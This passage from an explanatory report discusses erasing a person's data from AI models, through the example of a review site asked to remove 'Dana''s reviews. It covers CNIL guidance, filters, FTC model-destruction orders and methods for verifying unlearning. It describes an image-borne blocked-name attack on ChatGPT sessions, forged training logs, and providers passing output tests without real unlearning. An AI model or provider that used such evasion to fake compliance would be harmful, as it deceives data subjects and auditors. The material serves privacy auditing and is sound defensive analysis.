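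Juliussen and colleagues have the better reading of the text, but a French controller has to deal with the CNIL. Until a court settles the question, it is safer to treat cost as a reason to delay removing the data than as a reason never to remove it.

### "We cannot find you in the model"

A controller may try to avoid the question by arguing that it can't identify the person in its model. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not keep or collect extra information just to identify someone, and if it can show that it can't identify a person, most of that person's rights no longer apply. The CNIL accepts that developers of complex models will often be able to show this, because training spreads each record's contribution across many parameters.

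Graßhoff and colleagues warn that this could become a dangerous loophole. They make the guidance look more permissive than it is, however, by shortening a key sentence. In their version, the CNIL says that a controller generally cannot identify a particular person. In the full sentence, it says that a controller generally cannot find *all* the data that a model has memorised about a person *unless that person provides more information*. That leaves the controller with work to do:

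- It should tell people what information would help, such as a username or a prompt that makes the model reveal their data.
- If it still has the training data, it can look for the person there and then test whether the model has memorised what it finds.
- If it runs a generative model, it should have a prepared set of prompts for such tests.
- If it can't rule out memorisation, it should say so.

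The site could test whether the model has memorised Dana's review by giving it the first half and seeing whether it produces the rest. The site would have to switch off the assistant's search function first, because the assistant might otherwise find the review in a database. The CNIL points out that people can mistake text retrieved this way for something the model has memorised, and may then complain to the wrong company.

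A negative result from these tests proves little, because a model may reproduce a text in response to one prompt but not another. Dana would also struggle to guess which prompts would work. Graßhoff and colleagues add that testing a model for one person's data can expose other people's, and that it is debatable how far the law can oblige a controller to attack its own model.

The rules on record-keeping may widen the loophole. The CNIL's earlier version, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), required developers who collected text from the web to keep the address of every page. The 2026 version dropped this requirement. A controller that can't identify people also doesn't have to keep its training data just so that it can retrain later. Both rules have a sound privacy reason, since a large store of personal data is itself a risk. But a developer that keeps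 fewer records can more easily say that it can neither find Dana nor retrain without her data.

The review site could hardly use this excuse, because it knows which reviews Dana wrote, still has the data it trained on, and keeps a separate list of numbers for her in its recommendation model.

### What filters do

A filter blocks or alters some of what users type or a model produces, without changing the model itself. The CNIL accepts filters when retraining is disproportionate, but only if the controller shows that they are effective and that people cannot get around them.

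That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt to extract Dana's review, independent of the other attempts. Someone who tries 100 differently worded prompts then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that looks for the name "Dana" would also miss a request for "the visitor who waited forty minutes for cold eggs". If the site has published the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

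A simple filter would use a list of people who have asked for erasure. On the review site, the assistant would then discuss Priya but refuse to discuss Dana, and the refusal would suggest that Dana is in the training data and has asked to be removed. The list is also sensitive, so the site would have to protect it. The CNIL prefers general rules that stop the model from producing personal data about anyone, for example by detecting and replacing names. The assistant could write "a visitor" in place of every reviewer's name.

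In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI lifted the block, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Users soon found other names that caused the same error, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery case that he had helped to expose.

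The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story under Hood's name, which correcting a training file would not have done. But it also blocked every true statement about him and affected anyone else with the same name. Reporters used the list of blocked names to work out who had probably complained, which is the risk the CNIL describes. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an attacker could also use the block to interrupt a user's session, with an image containing a blocked name in faint type.

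Filters can also block too much when only one fact is wrong. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without blocking everything else about the person.

The insurance claimant may still be content with a filter, since he probably cares more about keeping his settlement secret than about the model's parameters. But the controller should call the filter a restriction on outputs, not an erasure.

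### What companies tell their users

Several AI companies say that opting out of training does not change existing models. LinkedIn told its users in 2024 that opting out stops future use of their data for AI training but does not affect training that has already taken place. Anthropic said something similar in August 2025, when it introduced a setting that lets it train on consumers' chats. If users turn the setting off, their stored chats are left out of future training runs but remain in runs already under way and models already trained.

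OpenAI's privacy policy has addressed a different problem, false statements about people. In it, OpenAI warned that it might be unable to correct every error because of how its models work, and offered instead to remove the person's information from ChatGPT's output. This amounts to filtering the output, which the policy described fairly.

These statements describe the past accurately but omit how long the influence will last. A model the company replaces in three months is a much smaller problem for Dana than one it licenses to others for five years. The site could tell her that it has deleted her reviews, that the current model learned from them, that the next model will not, and that it expects to retire the current one on 1 May. It could add that the assistant will not name any reviewer until then, and she could hold the site to each of those promises.

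### Orders to destroy a model

European regulators are debating whether a company has to retrain a model, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has repeatedly ordered companies to destroy theirs. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the older practice of making wrongdoers give up their profits. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm's history of the remedy, dates the FTC's first use of it to 2019, when the agency ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had harvested from Facebook users and any algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part," from that data.

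The case against Everalbum is close to Dana's situation. The company ran a photo storage app called Ever and promised to delete people's photos when they closed their accounts. According to the FTC, until at least October 2019 it kept the photos indefinitely instead. It also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses under the name Paravision.

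The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to destroy the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts. It gave the company 90 days to destroy face embeddings of users who had not given express consent by then. The 90-day deadline also applied to all "Affected Work Product", meaning any model or algorithm that the company had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data, even if those users had since consented. If a regulator applied the same wording to the review site, the site would have to destroy its whole language model even if only one of the reviews used to develop it had been collected unlawfully.

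Later orders used similar wording in quite different circumstances:

| Company | What it had to destroy | How it had to confirm this |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos from closed accounts, face embeddings without consent, and all models built with users' faces | Statements sworn under penalty of perjury |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected without parental consent, and any models built with children's data | A sworn statement |
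| Rite Aid, 2023 | Images from its facial recognition system, and any algorithms built with them | Yearly certification by its chief executive |
| OkCupid and Match Group, 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

WW and Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight, and the FTC alleged that they had collected health information without parents' permission. The settlement required them to pay a $1.5 million penalty and destroy any models built with the data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's commentary, objects that the FTC never accused them of training a model on the data and had not identified any model to destroy. If there was no such model, the order to destroy models required almost nothing of the companies. It may still have been useful, because it removed any incentive to hide one.

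The main problem at Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was how the system worked. The FTC said that its facial recognition produced thousands of false matches between 2012 and 2020. Staff followed innocent customers around the shops, searched them or called the police. False matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies to delete the images and algorithms, and could not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Destroying such a system protects future customers whether or not the company collected the images lawfully.

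In 2023 the FTC also ordered Ring, Amazon's camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, according to an article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Opinion 28/2024 accepts that European regulators, too, can order a model erased.

### Did the companies comply?

Everalbum's case has a public record because the World Privacy Forum, a research group, asked for one. The group reports in *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* that the FTC agreed to publish the company's compliance report without waiting for freedom-of-information requests.

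In that report, which cites records up to May 2022, Paravision (the company's new name) says in one sentence that it sent the FTC written statements on time, confirming that it had deleted everything the order required. It adds that it now trains its technology on public datasets, on images of consenting employees, and on images bought from suppliers who must obtain consent. The company swore to this account, but it had misled its users, and the account includes no test of the remaining models. The threat of prosecution for perjury gives the account some weight, and the FTC could interview staff and demand records.

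Paravision also described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world. So the order did not ruin the business, perhaps because the company had closed the Ever app months earlier and had time to prepare replacements. A developer that destroys a model keeps its staff and what they learned about which methods work.

The most recent deletion happened without an order. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, without telling the users. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Nobody outside the company knows how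 long it used those models before deleting them, or whether anyone built other models from them.

### For and against destruction

Mintz quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, who argued for the remedy on the grounds that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they develop with it. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept its models, which were the valuable part. Her colleague Rohit Chopra called deleting the models an "important course correction" after earlier settlements, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest.

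The limits on the FTC's powers strengthen this argument. The Next Web notes that the FTC can't fine a company for a privacy violation like OkCupid's. A settlement that doesn't require deletion may therefore amount to a promise to behave better.

The main objection to model deletion is that it ignores scale. Suppose a developer trained a model on ten million records and collected 1,000 of them unlawfully. Those records are 0.01% of the data, but an order covering models built "in part" with them would require deleting the whole model. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues that the remedy would often be disproportionate and contrary to law, and uses the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI as an example. He proposes questions that courts and regulators should ask before ordering it.

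Destroying a model can also hurt the wrong people. *When Algorithms Harm*, a summary of the legal scholar Christina Lee's work by the software vendor Captain Compliance, argues that many applications may depend on one model, while the people who collected the data escape the consequences. If a regulator destroyed the review site's recommendation model, the travel app and the hotel chain that had built on it could also lose their products, while the manager who decided to ignore users' objections might lose nothing.

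Both sides have a point, but they have different cases in mind. Destroying a model makes sense when unlawful data made up much of the training set, as at Everalbum, or when the system itself does harm, as at Rite Aid. It makes little sense for a request like Dana's, where the site collected the review lawfully and one person later decided to leave. A regulator could get most of the benefit by setting a deadline for the site to replace the model with one trained without her data. The outcome is the same as destroying the model and starting again, except that other users keep a working service in the meantime.

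The FTC now seems less willing to order the deletion of data and algorithms. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options were still available. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) notes that the settlement with OkCupid required no deletion, and neither did a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy. In December 2025 the FTC also withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of generating fake reviews. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it did so partly because the order burdened AI innovation. That reasoning would apply more strongly to an order to destroy a model, which the Rytr order did not involve.

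### Keeping people out of the model

A developer can avoid most of these disputes before training begins. The CNIL asks developers to anonymise their training data as a priority or, if they can't, to make sure that the trained model is anonymous.

The review site's language model has to learn how people write about food, but it doesn't have to learn what happened to a particular customer. The site could remove names, dates and unusual personal details from the reviews before training, and keep the originals in a database that the assistant searches when someone asks about a café. When Dana leaves, the site deletes her entries from the database, and the assistant can no longer find them. The CNIL notes that it is technically feasible for people to exercise their rights over a connected database of this kind. Removing personal details from the training data is less reliable, because a distinctive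 story can identify its author without a name.

Asking people before training also helps, because the developer never has to remove the influence of those who refuse. The FTC required Everalbum to get users' express consent before training any new face recognition model on their biometric data, with an explanation separate from the privacy policy. Earlier, when Everalbum began offering a choice about face recognition in its app, about 25% of the users who made a selection turned it off, according to the FTC.

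Short retention periods can limit how long a person's influence lasts. WW had to delete children's data within a year of the last use of the app, and Rite Aid had to delete biometric data within five years. These limits don't affect a model that a company keeps after deleting the data, and they may leave the company unable to retrain it. The site can solve this by also giving its models an expiry date. Suppose it trains a new model from scratch every quarter, using only the past twelve months of reviews. A review that Dana wrote on 15 January 2026 would be used for training for the last time on 1 January 2027, and its influence would end when the April model replaced the January one, even if she never asked for its erasure.

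The site can also wait before it trains. The 2024 version of the CNIL's guidance recommended a reasonable delay between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people could exercise their rights while removal was still easy. The 2026 version omits this advice, but following it has little downside. If the site assembles its data on 1 March, announces this to its users and starts training on 1 May, it can meet an erasure request from Dana on 10 April by deleting a few rows. The training data won't cover cafés that opened in March or April, but the assistant can look those up in the database. Whether or not the site waits, it should check its list of erasure requests again on the morning training starts.

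## Proving that erasure happened

If the review site tells Dana that it has erased her data, she can see that her profile is gone, but not whether the site rebuilt a ranking or retrained a model. According to the enforcement decisions that Sun and colleagues read, at least 17 European controllers have told people their data was erased when it wasn't.

### What the site can claim

The message could mean any of these:

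- The site ran a stated deletion or training procedure.
- No readable copy of the data remains in certain named systems.
- What the site shows and computes no longer depends on the data.
- No copy exists anywhere.

The site needs separate evidence for each. It can show the correct mean, for example, while Dana's rating sits in a backup.

How good the evidence has to be depends on who wants it and how dishonest the site might be. Dana can check only the website. An auditor can read the databases but has to trust that the site has disclosed all of them. Ordinary records and tests will catch most mistakes by a careless company that wants to comply, but not a company that is willing to falsify its logs to keep the data.

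No evidence can show that no copy exists anywhere, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. If an employee copied the ratings table to a memory stick in April, every log and test in June could look the same as if nobody had. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs that guard against dishonest model trainers, but concedes that nobody can stop a trainer who holds the data from secretly leaking it. The paper considers a leak unlikely because the data gives the trainer a competitive advantage, but that is also a reason for the trainer to keep the data. Cryptographers have designed deletion proofs for data held in quantum states, which nobody can copy, but those proofs don't apply to star ratings in an ordinary database. An honest message to Dana should leave out the claim that no copy exists.

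### Receipts and logs

A deletion receipt is a dated record of what a system deleted. If a review site signs the receipt digitally, the site can't later deny having issued it, so a user can use the receipt as evidence if her deleted review reappears. But the signature doesn't prove that the deletion happened, because a program can write "1 row deleted" after a deletion that failed.

Receipts can accurately show that a database ran a delete command, a storage engine reclaimed the bytes, and a data pipeline refreshed a cache. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that these together still don't establish that nobody can infer the deleted value from the system as a whole. They propose a machine-checkable certificate called a "deletion attestation". It would name the components it covers, state when the bytes are gone, and give a limit on what an observer can still infer, given a stated list of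 dependencies and outputs. How to combine certificates from many components without rechecking everything is an open problem.

An attestation also covers only the components it names, so an auditor should check that the list is complete before checking the certificates. The auditor can compare the list with the lineage graph and with the company's cloud storage bills, which may include systems that the engineers have forgotten. For AI assistants, the records needed for this check may not exist, since a pilot test in *Always-On Agents* found that current memory programs don't expose some of the fields needed to govern what they store.

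An auditor can check that no readable copy remains in a specific system by searching its raw storage for a distinctive phrase from the erased text, such as "forty minutes for cold eggs". This search finds forgotten duplicates that an ordinary query would miss, but it does not find compressed or encrypted copies, embeddings or paraphrases.

### Questioning the system

Another approach is to ask the system questions and see whether its answers reveal the data. For trained models, the usual test is membership inference, and developers often treat a result no better than chance as success. Shrishak considers this unreliable because a well-built model resists membership inference anyway. Such a model could pass the test with all of Dana's data still in it.

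The auditor should therefore run the test before the deletion as well. If the test couldn't detect Dana's data before the deletion, finding nothing afterwards isn't evidence that the data was erased. *AfterDeleteBench* doesn't include a version of the assistant that kept the record, so it measures what still leaks after a deletion but not how much the deletion removed.

Failing to extract something is weak evidence that it was erased, even when the test works. Suppose the auditor sends 300 prompts and none produces Dana's review. If 1% of such prompts produced it, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts would produce the review, but only for prompts like the ones they tried. If visitors sent 100,000 such prompts, the review could still appear hundreds of times.

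Such a test is much more sensitive if users prepare for it before handing over their data. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) had some users plant a secret marker in their data. For example, a user adds a small pattern of pixels to half of their photographs and labels those with a wrong category they choose. A model trained on the photographs learns to connect the pattern with that category. After requesting deletion, the user sends the model new photographs with the same pattern.

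Suppose the model picks the chosen category for 90% of marked photographs if it trained on the user's data, and for 10% if it didn't. The user sends five and accuses the company if at least three come back with that category. The chance of accusing an honest company is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%,

and the chance of missing a dishonest one is the same. With 30 queries, Sommer and colleagues got both error rates below 0.1%, even when only 5% of users planted markers. A company that used one of the best defences of the time weakened the markers, but the test still worked.

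The method doesn't suit Dana. She would have had to plan it before writing anything, and to post false ratings that mislead other visitors. She would also need more data than a few reviews provide, and a way to query the model without the site recognising her. Even then, she would be testing only one model that the site exposes, not the site's storage or other models.

All such tests share a weakness: the company under suspicion supplies the answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) found that a provider can pass output tests without changing what the model has learned, and that a test that compares the model's internal representations before and after unlearning is much harder to fool.

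### Comparing with a system that never held the data

The most direct evidence that an output no longer depends on Dana comes from comparing it with the output of a system that never held her data, as in the EDPB's with-and-without test. For the café's mean, the auditor only has to average the nine remaining ratings and check that the page shows 4.67.

To check that a site has erased Dana's data from a trained model, the auditor needs to compare it with models trained without her data. One such model is not enough, because training is partly random and two honest runs can end differently, like the 4.25 and the 4 in the earlier one-parameter example. An auditor who had seen only the 4.25 might wrongly accuse a site whose honest retraining gave 4. The auditor has to train several reference models to learn how much they normally vary, and by then the site could have released one of those instead.

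### The same model from different data

A model's parameters can't prove that erasure happened either, because the same parameters can come from different data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

Training programs usually process records in small batches and average their effects. Suppose a model consists of one number, its estimate of the typical rating on the site. The number starts at 4, and each step moves it halfway to the average of two ratings. A batch with Dana's 1 and Sam's 5 averages 3, so the model moves to 3.5. A batch with Priya's 4 and Omar's 2 has the same average and the same effect. Because both batches produce the same model, the site could replace Dana and Sam with Priya and Omar in its training log and claim that it never used Dana's rating, and the log would still match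 the model.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To hide the use of one image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose training step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the resulting parameters and the real ones was about 0.000001. When they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the distance stayed below 0.0001.

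They conclude that a company can't prove unlearning by showing that its model is close to a retrained one, since the original model might pass the same test. A saved training log isn't enough either, because the company could take the true log and alter only the steps that involve Dana. In their view, the company can instead prove that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

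Later work suggests that forging is harder to hide than this implies. Recomputing a training step can give a slightly different result because computers round numbers differently from run to run. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences and found that the errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who recomputes a forged step can spot it.

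Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason. They prove that the records able to imitate a given training step to within a tolerance ε fill only a tiny part of the space of possible records. As ε shrinks, the size of that part falls at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values in a record and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the record hardly affects the step. If d is 12 and r is 2, the exponent is 5, so making the tolerance ten times stricter makes this limit 100,000 times smaller.

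That theory assumes that data is spread smoothly over many possible values, so it doesn't fit star ratings well. A rating has only five possible values, and in a model that uses nothing else, anyone's one-star rating can replace Dana's, while a long review is much harder to imitate.

To detect forgery, the auditor also has to recompute at least one forged step. Suppose the site forged 50 steps out of 100,000 and the auditor recomputes 1,000 at random. The chance of including a forged step is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The auditor needs about 6,000 steps for a 95% chance, and the site must hand over the log before it learns which steps the auditor will pick. The auditor also needs access to the training data and the saved parameters. So although these papers dispute how easy forging is, they support Thudi and colleagues' advice to audit the procedure.

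### Cryptographic proofs

A company that doesn't want to show an auditor its data and models can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the auditor that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The company first publishes commitments to its training data and its model, like the salted commitments in the log, so that it can't swap either later. After an erasure, the company retrains, commits to the new model and proves that it trained this model on the committed data minus the records it had to remove.

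The system by Wang and colleagues attaches a bit to each piece of data. Changing Dana's bits from 1 to 0 removes her data from every calculation in the new training run. An outsider who checks the proof can't see which bits changed or how many.

Their system also makes forging harder by using verifiable random numbers to choose the batches, rather than letting the site choose them. With 256 records and batches of ten, this reduces the number of batches available to a cheating site from about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ to 26 in each pass through the data. This doesn't help if someone else's record has nearly the same effect as Dana's. The system can flag such records, but deleting them would remove other people's data, and Wang and colleagues leave that problem open.

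The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Wang and colleagues tested a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Larger models have required narrower claims:

- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only the training of a small add-on to a language model.
- Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, deal with models that people have personalised on their own devices. The device proves that it applied a prescribed approximate unlearning step, without revealing the personalised model.
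- Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, leave out training altogether. The company commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the company proves how well the model predicts them.

| Work | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One training step on 50 records | Network with four hidden neurons | 0.94 seconds |
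| Kaizen (2024), cited by Liang and colleagues | One training step | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One training step of an add-on | Language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Maheri and colleagues | A complete approximate unlearning step | Vision transformer, an image model | About 2 hours |
| Liang and colleagues | The model's score on chosen texts | Language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

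At 15 minutes a step, proving 10,000 steps of training would take 104 days. Proving the training of an add-on would take two to four days, and a laptop could check the final proof in about a fifth of a second. If the review site uses an add-on to adapt a bought language model to its reviews, it could feasibly repeat the adaptation without Dana's data and prove that it did, though the proof wouldn't cover the bought model.

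With Liang and colleagues' method, the company can't adjust the model after seeing the questions, as it could with ordinary questioning. The auditor could choose Dana's review as one of the texts. If the model predicts the review unusually well, it has probably memorised it. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence of erasure, for the same reason that any failure to extract something is.

A valid proof may also concern the wrong model. The site could retrain without Dana, prove that it did, and keep using the old model. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) raises a related problem for certified removal. The mathematics describes exact numbers, but a computer stores rounded ones, so the certificate has to cover the model that the company releases. A proof that a device applied an approximate method doesn't show that the method worked, or that nobody kept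 the previous version.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask for much less than cryptographic proof. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't prescribe any form of proof.

For models, the EDPB expects documents and attack tests to support a claim of anonymity, the CNIL expects evidence that filters work, and the FTC has accepted sworn statements. The GDPR also lets regulators demand information and enter a controller's premises when they investigate.

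A site that keeps good records of its procedure and tests the results is therefore probably doing what a European regulator would expect today.

### An audit plan for Dana's request

The audit has to begin before the deletion. The auditor lists everything in the closure of Dana's records, notes the current mean and ranking, and runs each test once while the data is still there. The site then erases the data on 1 June, and the auditor checks each object.

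| Object | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | How long the claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and review | No readable copy in the listed databases and caches | Searches of raw storage for distinctive phrases | Unlisted systems and private copies | Until the site restores a backup or adds a system |
| Backups | The last copy expires on 29 August, and the site repeats the erasure after any restore | A trial restore on a separate machine | An older backup that nobody listed | The promise about restores ends on 29 August |
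| Mean and ranking | Both use only the nine remaining ratings | The auditor recalculates them | Pages that visitors saved | Until the code changes or the site publishes a new chart |
| Log entry | The site has destroyed the rating and its salt | Inspection of the store where the salt was | A copy of the salt | As long as the hash function stays secure |
| Recommendation model | The site trained it from fresh parameters without Dana's rows | The auditor repeats the run or samples its steps | Other people's choices that followed her rating | Until the next training run |
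| Assistant's notes | The site deleted or rewrote every note in the closure | The lineage record, and questions before and after | Paraphrases, and text that bypassed the record | Until someone mentions the same facts again |
| Language model | A filter blocks the review now, and the next version will not use it | Test prompts now, and the next list of training data later | The current model still carries her influence | Until the site replaces the model |
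| Data sent to an analytics firm | The site told the firm about the erasure | The dated notice and the reply | What the firm did | Until the site sends more data |

The claims about the mean and the recommendation model are the strongest, because the auditor can repeat the work. The claim about the language model is the weakest, because for now it depends on a filter.

New data can make a correct June result out of date. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that new records can strengthen a link that was previously too weak to reveal anything, and that an updated model may predict the deleted value better. Suppose the café's owner posts in September, "Sorry again about the eggs, Dana." Combined with a page that someone saved in May, this post connects Dana to the complaint. New data can lower the risk as well as raise it, so the site can't use the June result to predict the risk in December and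 has to repeat the inference check after each major change.

The site can't do all this for every request, but it can test the process with invented people. Every quarter it could create 100 test accounts that review a hidden café, erase them in the usual way and search for remaining traces. If it finds none, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of similar requests leave traces its searches can find, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 5%.

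### When the evidence identifies Dana

An audit creates new records about the person who asked for erasure. The receipt contains Dana's name. The auditor needs a copy of her review to search for it, and a copy of the old model to compare with the new one. A public notice that the site removed one user's records on 1 June would identify her to a friend who noticed her profile disappear that day.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) measures evidence of unlearning in a language model by how much less likely a text has become. For each word or part of a word, it takes the logarithm of the probability in the original model, subtracts the logarithm of the probability in the new one, and then averages the differences. If the original gave each word of Dana's review a probability of 0.5 and the new model gives it 0.01, the gap is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.01), or about 3.9. A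 large gap for her review and almost none for other people's is evidence that the company acted on her request. But if the new model is unusually bad at predicting her review, outsiders may notice that too.

One study tested eleven unlearning methods on how well they made a model forget, preserved its other abilities, hid what it had forgotten, and provided evidence of the forgetting. None did well on all four, and three provided no usable evidence. The study's remedy uses extra training to widen the gap in log-probability to about 6, which makes each word roughly 400 times less likely. To keep outsiders from noticing what was forgotten, the original model writes the answers, and the system rejects any draft with a large gap.

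The second part amounts to a filter, which is a poor fit for erasure because the company has to keep and run the model that learned from Dana's review. The first part also has a drawback. The company trains the model specifically to produce the evidence, so a wide gap shows that the company changed how the model treats the review, but not that it removed everything the model learned from it.

The site can limit what the rest of the evidence reveals. It can put a random number on the receipt instead of a name and let Dana keep the document that links the number to the name. It can publish one proof for a month's requests and show each person privately that the proof covers their records. Chakraborty and colleagues also cite research on hiding real social media deletions among decoys, and the site's invented accounts could serve as decoys here.

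The auditor should delete the search phrases and the old recommendation model once the last test is over, which for the backups means after 29 August. The site may keep its own copy of the receipt for as long as it might need it to defend against a complaint, and should then delete it too.
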